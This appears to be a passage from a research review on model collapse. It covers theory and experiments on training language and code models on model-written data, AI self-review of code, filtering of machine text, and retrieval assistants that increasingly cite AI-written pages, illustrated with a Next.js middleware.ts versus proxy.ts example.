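Marchi and colleagues present their theorem as a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data, and conclude that labs need more human data than earlier work implied. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can't establish a minimum. For the middleware.ts and proxy.ts question at a temperature of 1, with perfect training, the condition requires several hundred human answers for each synthetic one, but the equation converges to the human shares with any positive amount of human data.

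A rare group can lose what made it distinctive even when the overall numbers look stable. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on pools of 128 examples that mixed fresh real examples with the previous model's output, and added random disturbance to some of the synthetic examples before retraining. In tests on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The disturbance had pushed other pictures into the bag category while scattering the real bags. The equivalent for code might be many pages that mention proxy.ts but few that use it correctly.

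### A question the first round missed

The averages in these mathematical models can hide a single question that a trained model gets wrong permanently. Amin and colleagues constructed a case in which a model learns to label points, and one point makes up only $1/n$ of the data, where $n$ is the batch size. With $n=100$, the first batch misses that point about 37% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. The model then has to guess the label and may guess wrong.

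In later rounds, each label for that point comes either from a person, who is right, or from the previous model, which repeats the guess. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data, so in effect it takes a majority vote on that point. If more than half of the labels come from the model, the wrong ones may stay in the majority forever. Their lead changes like a biased random walk, and with a synthetic share $s$ above one half, the chance that it never falls back to zero is $2s-1$, or 80% when 90% of the labels are synthetic.

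The guaranteed long-run error for $n=100$ is only about 0.1%, because it comes from a point that rarely comes up and the average includes runs where the first model was lucky. It would barely show up on a benchmark, but in the other runs, a developer who asks about that point gets the wrong answer every time.

Amin and colleagues also show that other training methods escape the trap at any level of contamination short of 100%. One of their algorithms occasionally releases a model that answers at random, and learns only from the batches that follow. Random answers are right half the time, so the correct human labels tip the majority toward the right answer. They more or less concede that no company would release such a model. A second algorithm uses the fact that the lab knows what its previous model would have answered, so any label that contradicts that model must come from a person. This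 works only if all the synthetic data comes from the lab's own last model, whereas on the web an answer that contradicts Claude may have come from ChatGPT.

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a related problem as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and shows the learner one valid string per round. The learner must produce strings too, and it wins if, from some point on, all of them are valid and new. With replay, the opponent may also show the learner its own earlier output, including its mistakes.

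An obvious defence is to ignore anything the learner has already written. But if a person later writes the same valid string, the learner has to ignore that as well, and loses a piece of real evidence. Whether this matters depends on what winning requires:

- If one fixed number of examples has to be enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference. The learner restricts its output for an initial period and then proceeds as usual.
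- If the number may depend on the language, replay makes the game unwinnable for some collections that were winnable before, including some whose languages one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- If the learner only has to succeed eventually, after seeing every valid string, replay is harmless for all collections that one can number in this way, but not for some larger ones.
- If the learner has to commit to a whole language in each round, and the opponent may show it anything from any language it has committed to, replay can make even a finite collection unwinnable.

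The last version most closely resembles releasing a model that anyone can use to fill the web with its output. But these results concern a hostile opponent and a learner with unlimited computing power, so they show what is possible in principle, not how likely or how fast a real model would fail.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, often more than one in the same paper. Applied to the example of 100 answers, the definitions give these verdicts:

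| Collapse means that ... | Replace | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| average error rises catastrophically | Yes, up to 100-fold | No, it rises by about 64% |
| average error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| average error grows without limit | No | No |
| variety shrinks to nothing | Yes | No |
| extra data helps less than real data would | Yes | Yes |
| whole groups of answers vanish or blur together | Yes | No |
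| rare answers vanish | Yes | No |
| answers appear that no person gave | No | No |

In the third row, the error under replacement is limited even though the pool ends with a single answer, because shares can't go below 0% or above 100%. The error under replacement in the regression example has no such limit. The last row is "No" only because resampling can't produce new answers, whereas a real language model can write the hybrid file from the logging example.

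Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same curve shows collapse. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who coined "Model Autophagy Disorder", trained an image generator repeatedly on a growing pool of real and generated faces. Its error, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group considered this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not dispute the measurements, but considered them evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

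Whether the regression example counts as collapse also depends on the definition. After ten generations of accumulation, the error is 0.74, compared with 0.48 for the first model and 0.033 for a model trained on the same amount of real data. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition this is not collapse, because the error is bounded. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's definition it is, because the final error is higher than the first model's. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data, and by that standard the error is 22 times too high.

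Schaeffer and colleagues don't argue for any one definition, but they predict that average error will not explode as data accumulates. Two of the four, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so they aren't neutral on this. The four acknowledge a gap in their argument. Labs can't train on everything that accumulates, and although experiments suggest that the error stabilises when a lab draws a fixed-size sample from the growing pool, nobody had proved this at the time. They also expect models to lose some rare material, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

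## Experiments that retrain models on model output

The calculations so far deal with one kind of error at a time. A real language model can make several at once, so researchers have also run the training loop on actual networks, mostly small ones.

### The experiment behind the worry

Much of the public concern goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues), which *Nature* published in July 2024. A preprint had circulated since 2023.

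The team wanted to know what would happen to later versions of GPT once models had written much of the web. They tested this on a much smaller language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower set of texts) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

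They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text outside the training set:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\big(\text{average of } -\log p(\text{next token})\big)$$

A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. The later models, trained on generated text, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, at around 54 to 62. They were clearly worse, but they kept roughly two thirds to three quarters of the original improvement.

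The sample outputs look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture and dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Most of the generated text became more predictable, meaning that the first model gave it a higher probability. A small part became text that the first model would almost never have written. So the models lost variety and picked up new errors.

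The team generated the text with beam search, which probably made the decline worse. Beam search tracks the five most probable continuations and outputs the best one, so it favours common text, much as a temperature below 1 does. To test whether repeated phrases explained the decline, the team penalised repetition, and perplexity doubled. But the penalty also distorts the text, because it forces the model away from its most probable choices.

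In a milder version, every generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, and performance degraded only slightly.

Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author of the position paper on definitions, built on that result in *Comments on Shumailov et al*. Schaeffer objected that the main experiment discarded all earlier data after each generation and kept the dataset the same size, which no lab does. Even the milder version replaced 90% of the data. In Schaeffer's view, journalists who ask how humanity can avoid model collapse are assuming a threat that current practice doesn't pose.

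The Nature paper's own description of the problem supports this objection. The caption of its first figure describes each generation's output being added to the earlier data and presents this as what happens on the internet, but the language experiments replaced the earlier data. However, Shumailov and colleagues had reason to think their test was mild, because fine-tuning keeps a model close to where it started. They also recommended preserving the original data and securing new human text, which their critics are unlikely to dispute. The two sides disagree mostly about whether model output will replace earlier training data or be added to it.

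### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose regression bound appeared in the previous section, tested the alternative on language models. They trained four small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The next model started from random weights and was trained on either the new dataset alone or all the data so far.

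When new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story rose with each generation for every model size. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the difference. To check this, the team ran the replace regime with a dataset that grew at the same pace. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered too.

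GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment is also machine text. The comparison is still valid because it only needs a fixed target, but the experiment doesn't measure how much degradation would occur if the real data were richer human writing.

The error here is also an average over kindergarten stories, which are simple text, so it would barely change if rare answers became rarer. The earlier temperature calculation predicts that rare answers keep getting rarer under accumulation if the model favours likely text. A similar loss did appear in images. When the team trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces, the error rose slowly under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in obvious ways, such as gender, but the generators seemed to have stopped producing glasses and accessories. Under replacement, they ended up producing a single face.

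So accumulation protects common features of the data better than uncommon ones. Its guarantee also holds only under certain conditions. Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs artificial cases that don't meet those conditions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Collapse or Thrive?*, 2024) repeated the comparison on larger models. They fine-tuned the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 instruction-following examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. Over ten generations, error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data and stayed stable when the output was added to it.

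Because labs can't train on everything that accumulates, Kazdan and colleagues also tried training on a fixed-size random sample of the growing pool. In five settings, the error fell between those of the other two regimes. It usually levelled off, but higher than with full accumulation.

Experiments that keep the old data and add new text to it are probably the closest to what labs do. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed what companies have published about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that successive versions reused old datasets and added new web text. The companies have disclosed little about their data since 2023, so this is evidence about older models.

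### Scarce and plentiful human data

Kazdan and colleagues also asked how useful synthetic data is when some human data is available. They had a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B write 100,000 answers, kept the 55,000 that were short enough, and mixed them in different proportions with 128 to 12,000 real examples.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the model, and the best amount was around 1,024 synthetic examples. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. The harm was large enough that a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one containing ten times as many real examples. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in the results, and their share of the mixture explained 34%.

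The synthetic answers came from a model that had apparently trained on the full HelpSteer2 dataset, so a model with only 128 real examples was learning from one that had seen thousands. Few people have written about the newly renamed proxy.ts, and synthetic pages about it would help in the same way only if the model that writes them knows the feature, for instance because the documentation is in its input.

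### Models that learn from one another

On the web, a model trains on pages that many different models wrote. Vu and colleagues simulated this with pairs of models. Each pair shared a public dataset of books. One model also had a private set of science questions, and the other had a private set of grade-school maths problems. In each generation, both models responded to prompts from their private sets and added their responses to a common pool.

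The table shows the cross-entropy loss of Llama 3.2 1B after 15 generations. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better.

| Synthetic share of training data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 0% | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
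| 50% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When half of the training data was synthetic, each model performed roughly as well as before on its own subject and improved a good deal on the other's. When all of it was synthetic, the maths model lost much of its ability in maths. The results were similar for two other models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and for groups of three models.

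The improvement comes from information that one model had and the other lacked, so there would be none if both had trained on exactly the same texts. Model-written pages can therefore help with software that changes. If a model's training data predates the name proxy.ts, its successor can learn the name from pages that a newer model wrote.

However, the models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the models' answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same numerical representation. On science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, and fell to 0.70 with no synthetic data. This matters to a developer who asks a second assistant to check the first, since two models that share their training text may also share their mistakes.

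The experiment measures how well models predict text, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. The prompts also came from the private sets, so every synthetic text was on a useful subject, while web pages are rarely that well targeted. The setup is pessimistic in one respect, because it adds no new human text after the start.

### Code models that train on their own code

None of these experiments tests a model by running programs it writes. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to the technical questions in this report. The researchers were worried about a loop in which AI tools write code that goes into public repositories, later models train on those repositories, and AI increasingly does the reviewing that used to keep bad code out.

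The experiments used four small open models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. The main runs added no outside code.

There were five review rules:

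- No review: keep everything.
- Compile: keep programs that Python can parse and compile.
- Quality: keep programs of at least 50 tokens that don't repeat themselves too much.
- Perplexity: have the model write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter that it finds most predictable.
- Self-score: have the model write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter for which it most strongly prefers the word "good" to "bad".

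Song and colleagues call the compile and quality rules "external gates" because they don't depend on the model, and they call the perplexity and self-score rules "self-gates."

The main tests were HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, and HumanEval+, which has the same problems with stricter checks. Without review, Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 45.1% to 4.9%, or from 74 solved problems to 8. The score fell by a third in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, a harder test of competition problems, it fell from 23.8% to zero.

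The next table gives the number of HumanEval+ problems solved at the start and after the fifth round, converted from the published percentages.

| Model | Start | No review | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | 28 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| StarCoder2 | 45 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61 | 7 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
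| Code Llama | 47 | 22 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

Every run ended far below its starting point. The ranking of the review rules is more surprising, because the paper recommends external checks, yet the model's own "good or bad" score ranked first for three of the four models.

That ranking is weak evidence in either direction. The self-score leads the runner-up by three or four problems. Song and colleagues describe drawing 200 answers per problem, but the published HumanEval scores are all whole numbers of problems out of 164, as one answer per problem would give. If they drew only one, the score of a model that solves 10% of problems on average would vary by about four problems from run to run by chance.

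The ranking also changes on MBPP+, a set of introductory Python tasks. Training without review did best, but its average score over the four models still fell from 43.9% to 12.2%. The average fell to 10.5% with perplexity review, 9.9% with quality, 8.6% with self-score and 8.1% with compile.

### What a review rule does to the training data

The paper's theory is more useful than its rankings. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with program $c$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the probability that the review accepts that program. The accepted programs, which become the next training set, have the distribution

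$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x,c')}$$

The denominator is the share of the model's output that passes review, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Suppose a model answers the logging request with proxy.ts 5% of the time and with middleware.ts otherwise. A reviewer who accepts every proxy.ts answer and half of the others raises the proxy.ts share of the training data to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 9.5%. If each new model learns the accepted shares exactly, the odds of a proxy.ts answer double every round and its share reaches about 63% after five rounds, so training on model output improves the model in this case.

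The formula also shows two limits of a review. If the gate accepts both answers equally often, as a check that the code compiles would, their shares don't change. If the model never writes proxy.ts, the share of answers that use it stays at zero whatever the acceptance rate, because reviewing only filters answers the model already gives.

Song and colleagues' main theorem concerns a model that reviews itself. Suppose that it accepts everything it is likely to write with the same probability $\kappa$. Then

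$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,\kappa}{\kappa \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)} = p(c \mid x)$$

The $\kappa$ cancels, so the training data is the same as with no review. They call this a rubber stamp. A model might gradually become one because its preferences as a reviewer change along with its writing style.

However, the algebra is the same for any reviewer, including a compiler that accepts nearly everything. In the fifth round, the compile rule passed 89.8% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote, so it hardly changed the mixture.

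Review can also be worse than no review. A rule that keeps the answers a model finds most predictable, as the perplexity rule does, would keep middleware.ts and discard proxy.ts, so the rare correct answer would disappear sooner than without any review.

The theorem doesn't describe the self-score rule as the team ran it, because that rule always keeps the best-scoring quarter of the model's output and the share it accepts can't rise. But the scores can lose any relation to correctness, and then the model trains on an arbitrary quarter of its output. Song and colleagues report that scores rose while correctness fell, though their tables list only the acceptance rate, a constant 25%.

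The paper also gives a condition under which AI review is safe. If the AI reviewer's acceptance probability never differs from a sound external reviewer's by more than $\varepsilon$, and the external reviewer accepts at least a fraction $z_0$ of the output, the training data they select differ by at most $2\varepsilon/z_0$, summed over all programs. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.2, so at most a tenth of the training data changes. If only one program in ten is acceptable, the bound rises to 1, so up to half of the training data could change. The AI reviewer therefore has to be more reliable when the model writes fewer acceptable programs.

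### Why the code models got worse

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs outside verification. That may well be right, but their experiments don't test it, because neither external gate checked whether a program gave the right answer. A program can compile, or be long and varied, and still be wrong.

The measure of whether programs ran was also generous. The team executed 500 generated programs per setup. With the compile rule, 88.2% counted as passing after the first round, but only 12.0% ran without an error. The other 76.2% stopped because an import failed, which the measure counts as a pass. An import can fail because the test machine lacks a valid library, but also because the library doesn't exist or has moved, which is the kind of error that outdated or invented knowledge produces.

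A larger gap is that the study reports no control run in which the same models were trained in the same way on 5,000 programs written by people. The training loss was very low, around 0.04 for Qwen2.5-Coder in the last round, so the model gave each next token of its training text a probability of about 96% on average. Either it had nearly memorised the programs or the programs were very repetitive. Intensive training on 5,000 programs could damage a small model whoever wrote them, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 74 problems to 8 came from the machine-written code and how much from the training recipe.

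In a side experiment, the team replaced 5% of each batch with fresh, verified code from outside the loop. That run kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% for the same filter without fresh code and 36% for no filter. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula predicts only a small benefit from a 5% share over five rounds, which is consistent with the lack of improvement but doesn't explain why the run with fresh code came last.

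Single runs vary a lot in this setting, which may explain the result. A run kept only 4% of its HumanEval score when 5% of the compile rule's decisions were randomly reversed. A run with 20% reversed kept 26%, and one with none reversed kept 23%.

Song and colleagues suggest another mechanism for the loss of variety. In a linear approximation, each round of training multiplies the variation among programs along each direction by a factor specific to that direction, which multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. If the factor is 1 for the strongest direction and 0.9 for the next, the second direction loses about two thirds of its variance in five rounds. They did not measure these factors in the four models, so this is only a possible explanation.

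### Synthetic code that has to pass a test

In commercial training, unlike in this experiment, labs keep their old data and add to it. They also often use a strong model to write training text for a weaker one, and they can run model-written code before training on it.

Training once on model-written data can work very well for code. One example in Song and colleagues' survey of earlier work is phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), phi-1 trained on about 6 billion tokens of filtered web text and about 1 billion tokens written by GPT-3.5, and it solved 50.6% of HumanEval. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is slightly larger, began the recursive experiment at 45.1%. Magicoder, with 7 billion parameters, trained on problems that a GPT model had written around real snippets of code, and reached 70.7%. Neither project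 repeated the process, so the results show that a model can learn from model-written code, but not that a chain of models can keep doing so.

Other systems do train a model on its own output, but with an external check in between. SelfCodeAlign, from 2024, has a model write coding tasks and solutions and keeps the solutions that pass when executed. Two 2025 methods use the check as a reward. RLEF trains a code model on the results of running its programs, and DeepSeek-R1 was trained on problems whose answers a fixed rule can verify. In the formula, $r$ now depends on whether the answer is right, and repeated training moves probability towards correct programs instead of common ones.

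Labs now train code models on tested programs that the models wrote themselves, because doing so makes the models better. This is the strongest reason to doubt that training on model output must degrade code models.

The tests have to cover what matters, which for the logging request means using the current version of Next.js and treating a deprecation warning as a failure. Even then, they can only help a model that sometimes writes proxy.ts, so the model has to learn that name from documentation or from people.

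### Screening out machine text and copies

Prose often can't be checked by running it, and a lab that wants to keep machine text out of its training data has to recognise it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a whole collection of documents before training. It uses three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability differs between three small language models. This difference tends to be smaller for machine text.

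The method computes the average $\mu$ of these statistics, and the matrix $\Sigma$ of how they vary together, on text from before generative AI was common. A new collection with statistics $f$ then gets the score

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

which is its distance from normal human text, adjusted for how much human text varies anyway. A lab can discard the most suspicious parts until the rest falls below a threshold.

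The score ranked collections by how much machine text they contained, and it still worked on text from model families the team had held out. Setting the threshold was harder because human legal documents, clinical notes and source code are repetitive, and a simple cut-off raised false alarms four times as often as intended. A more careful calibration brought the false-alarm rate close to the target.

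It is less clear whether the screening is worth doing. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, at least at their small scale. Removing more text than was actually synthetic also carried a risk. The score also reflects how a text was written, not whether it is correct. On Next.js 16, for example, such a filter might keep a person's outdated tutorial on middleware.ts and remove a model's accurate explanation of proxy.ts.

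Duplicated text is easier to find than model-written text, and its harm is better established. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. Models trained on a version with duplicates removed reproduced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

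Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic measured how repeated training data harms a model in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They repeated 0.1% of a training set 100 times, so that copies made up about a tenth of the text. A model with 800 million parameters trained on this data performed like one half its size. They attribute this to the model using capacity to memorise the repeated passages.

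Scraper sites could hurt models if labs didn't remove duplicates. Deduplication works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the original, but it doesn't remove 950 tutorials that each explain middleware.ts differently.

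## Simulations of assistants that retrieve AI-written pages

Because the retrieval loop needs no retraining, an assistant's answer can change within days of a new page going online.

A single page has far more influence when a model retrieves it than when the model trains on it. One more article about proxy.ts changes almost nothing among trillions of training tokens, but it is a tenth of the material for an answer that draws on ten search results. Random copying also removes variety faster when there are fewer answers to copy. In the earlier example, copying 100 answers at random removed 1% of the variety per round, whereas copying ten would remove 10%.

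Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, ran 60 rounds of such a loop in about eight hours. In each round, three open models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, read posts about cryptocurrencies and each wrote one sentence on the prospects of Bitcoin, which joined the pool for the next round. The pool grew from 20 posts to about 200, and the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5 on the team's scale. Part of this fall may be an artefact of sample size. Each model read a random half of the pool, so its sample grew from ten posts to about 100, and large samples resemble one another more than small ones do, regardless of who wrote the posts.

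Eight hours is only the computing time. On the web, the pace depends on how quickly people publish model answers and search engines index them, which the simulations don't measure.

### Turning answers into sources

A much larger simulation appeared in August 2026. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used 1,019 questions, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and more than a million model calls. Each simulation followed the same steps:

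1. Collect real pages that a commercial assistant had cited for the question. These came from ChatGPT for the OpenAI models and from Google's AI Overviews for Gemini and Claude.
2. Have the model write ten answers from those pages, citing the ones it uses.
3. Strip the citations from an answer and have the same model expand it into an online article without changing the answer.
4. Put the article among the pages, shuffle them, and go back to step 2.

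The three variants differ in what happens to the original pages:

- Replace All: ten new articles take the place of every page in each round, for 10 rounds.
- Replace One: one article takes the place of one original page in each round, for 20 rounds. The last original is gone by round 10.
- Search: the originals stay in a pool that gains one article per round, for 30 rounds. A search tool picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

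Replace All is the retrieval version of the replace regime. The Search variant resembles the accumulate regime but offers less protection, because a lab that accumulates data still trains on the old pages, whereas an old page in a search pool has no effect unless the search tool retrieves it.

Druck and Smith used entity questions, which ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and editorial questions, which are open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They counted an entity question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round listed the same things. For editorial questions, GPT-5.2 compared ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and all ten had to be paraphrases. This second test is slightly lenient, because if nine answers agree and one differs, ten random pairs will miss the odd one out about 8% of the time.

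Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table shows the share of questions in that state before and after the loop for GPT-5.2 Chat, which ChatGPT was using at the time.

| Variant | Entity questions, start | Entity questions, end | Editorial questions, start | Editorial questions, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
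| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

In the Replace One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed on 92% of entity questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 80%. In Druck and Smith's control, which added no self-written pages, the answers did not collapse and varied only as much as expected from repeated sampling.

In the Replace One runs, the first article raised the share of collapsed entity questions from 3% to 23%. Replacing every page at once raised it only to 29%. More than three quarters of the entity questions had still not collapsed after the first article, so a single article can trigger collapse but usually does not.

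Which items stayed in the answers depended largely on chance. In a run on the best video games of all time, Half-Life appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by round 10. Nine runs of one question about Twitch streamers ended with different sets of names. Even items that appeared in every answer at the start dropped out 7–10% of the time.

The simulation is pessimistic because it adds no new human writing after the first round. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to be more visible in AI search and so has an interest in finding that one well-placed article can reshape an answer. However, they published their raw data and left out several settings that made collapse faster, such as feeding in raw answers instead of articles. For *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, Axios asked the AI companies for a response. OpenAI replied that it is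 "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, which leaves open whether ChatGPT already filters AI-written pages.

### Own writing or a better fit?

The models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. In round 2 of Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the self-written pages, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. AI authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the preference. About 40% of the original pages in this test were probably AI-written, yet hardly any answers had collapsed before the loop began.

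Quality partly explains why GPT-5.2 cited its own pages more often. The model rated them higher on most measures, especially for how directly they answered the question. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own pages and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression controlling for all eight quality scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the chance of a citation.

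Druck and Smith suggest that the model favours its own text, but the experiment can't separate that from two other explanations. An article the model wrote itself answers the exact question the model will be asked, and it gives the answer the model would probably have given anyway. Testing one model on another's articles would help, and they list this as future work.

Older data suggest that models share a taste for model-written text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions. Let $y_{ij}$ be how often model $j$ chose the text by model $i$ over the human one:

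$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the appeal of model $i$'s writing to all choosers, and $b_j$ is model $j$'s general preference for model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the added preference for its own writing, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Across 21,828 choices, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models' shared preference was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

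In a second dataset, where models answered questions from one retrieved and one generated passage, the bonus was 14.8 points. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage in this dataset repeats the answer the model would already give, so the effect of its writing can't be separated from the effect of its existing answer. Druck and Smith's articles have the same problem. Żatuchin also sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The re-analysed models are old, and the newest is from 2024.

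If different companies' assistants share this preference, an article written by one company's assistant could influence the others about as much as it influences that company's own, so filtering out a model's own text would not be enough.

The preference seems weaker on factual questions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people or models. Both rated model-written passages higher when asked about general quality. When asked how well a passage answered the question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but Llama 2 still rated its own passages half a point higher out of five on one of two datasets. In their final answers, the models showed no overall preference for their own text, and a passage's factual correctness had a clear effect.

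### Stable answers from machine-written results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 factual questions with known answers and ten Google results for each. They had GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 search-optimised articles per question from combinations of those results, and added the articles to the pool one at a time. At the end, 20 of the 30 pages for each question, or 67%, were AI-written.

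Two rankers then each picked the top ten pages. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, and the other was GPT-5 nano. With either ranker, about 80% of the top ten were AI-written, compared with the 67% expected from random picking. Answer accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with GPT-5 nano.

The accuracy held up because the articles were good. A stronger model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the pages they came from. Many of the original pages probably lacked the answer, so an article that combined several pages was more likely to include it. Combining pages doesn't always help with software questions. The outdated pages about Next.js all give the same wrong answer, so an article that combines them will repeat it with more confidence.

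Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because the answers look fine while the variety of sources shrinks. However, they made every article from the original pages and none from earlier answers, so errors could not build up from round to round.

They also tested low-quality pages containing plausible but false claims. The keyword ranker placed many of these in the top ten. The language model kept out nearly all of them, but it costs much more to run. The model that wrote the answers cited hardly any of the bad pages, so accuracy fell only slightly with the keyword ranker.

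A ranking model can presumably detect a wrong fact more easily if it has learned the right one. This helps with settled facts, but a ranker that finished training before October 2025 might treat a correct page about proxy.ts as wrong.

### Right and wrong answers both become fixed

Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers to them have "already collapsed (correctly)". Axios makes a similar point, that nobody wants variety when asking who won the Super Bowl. This reasoning depends on the answers being correct, and an earlier simulation shows why that matters.

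In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-round loop on 200 questions from each of four trivia datasets. Five models, including GPT-3.5, answered each question, and their answers went into the search index for the next round. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but by the end humans had written less than 10% of the top 50 results. The design partly explains this, because by then the models had written about 50 answers to each question, enough to fill the list.

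The effect on individual questions is more worrying. At the start, the top five results for a question often contained a mix of right and wrong answers. After ten rounds, the results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never did for the others. The share of questions that switched between right and wrong from one round to the next also fell below 1% in the later rounds.

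The average does not show this, just as it did not in Amin and colleagues' example of a point the first batch missed. Searching no longer helps someone whose question is in the wrong group, because the correct page that could have fixed the answer now ranks lower.

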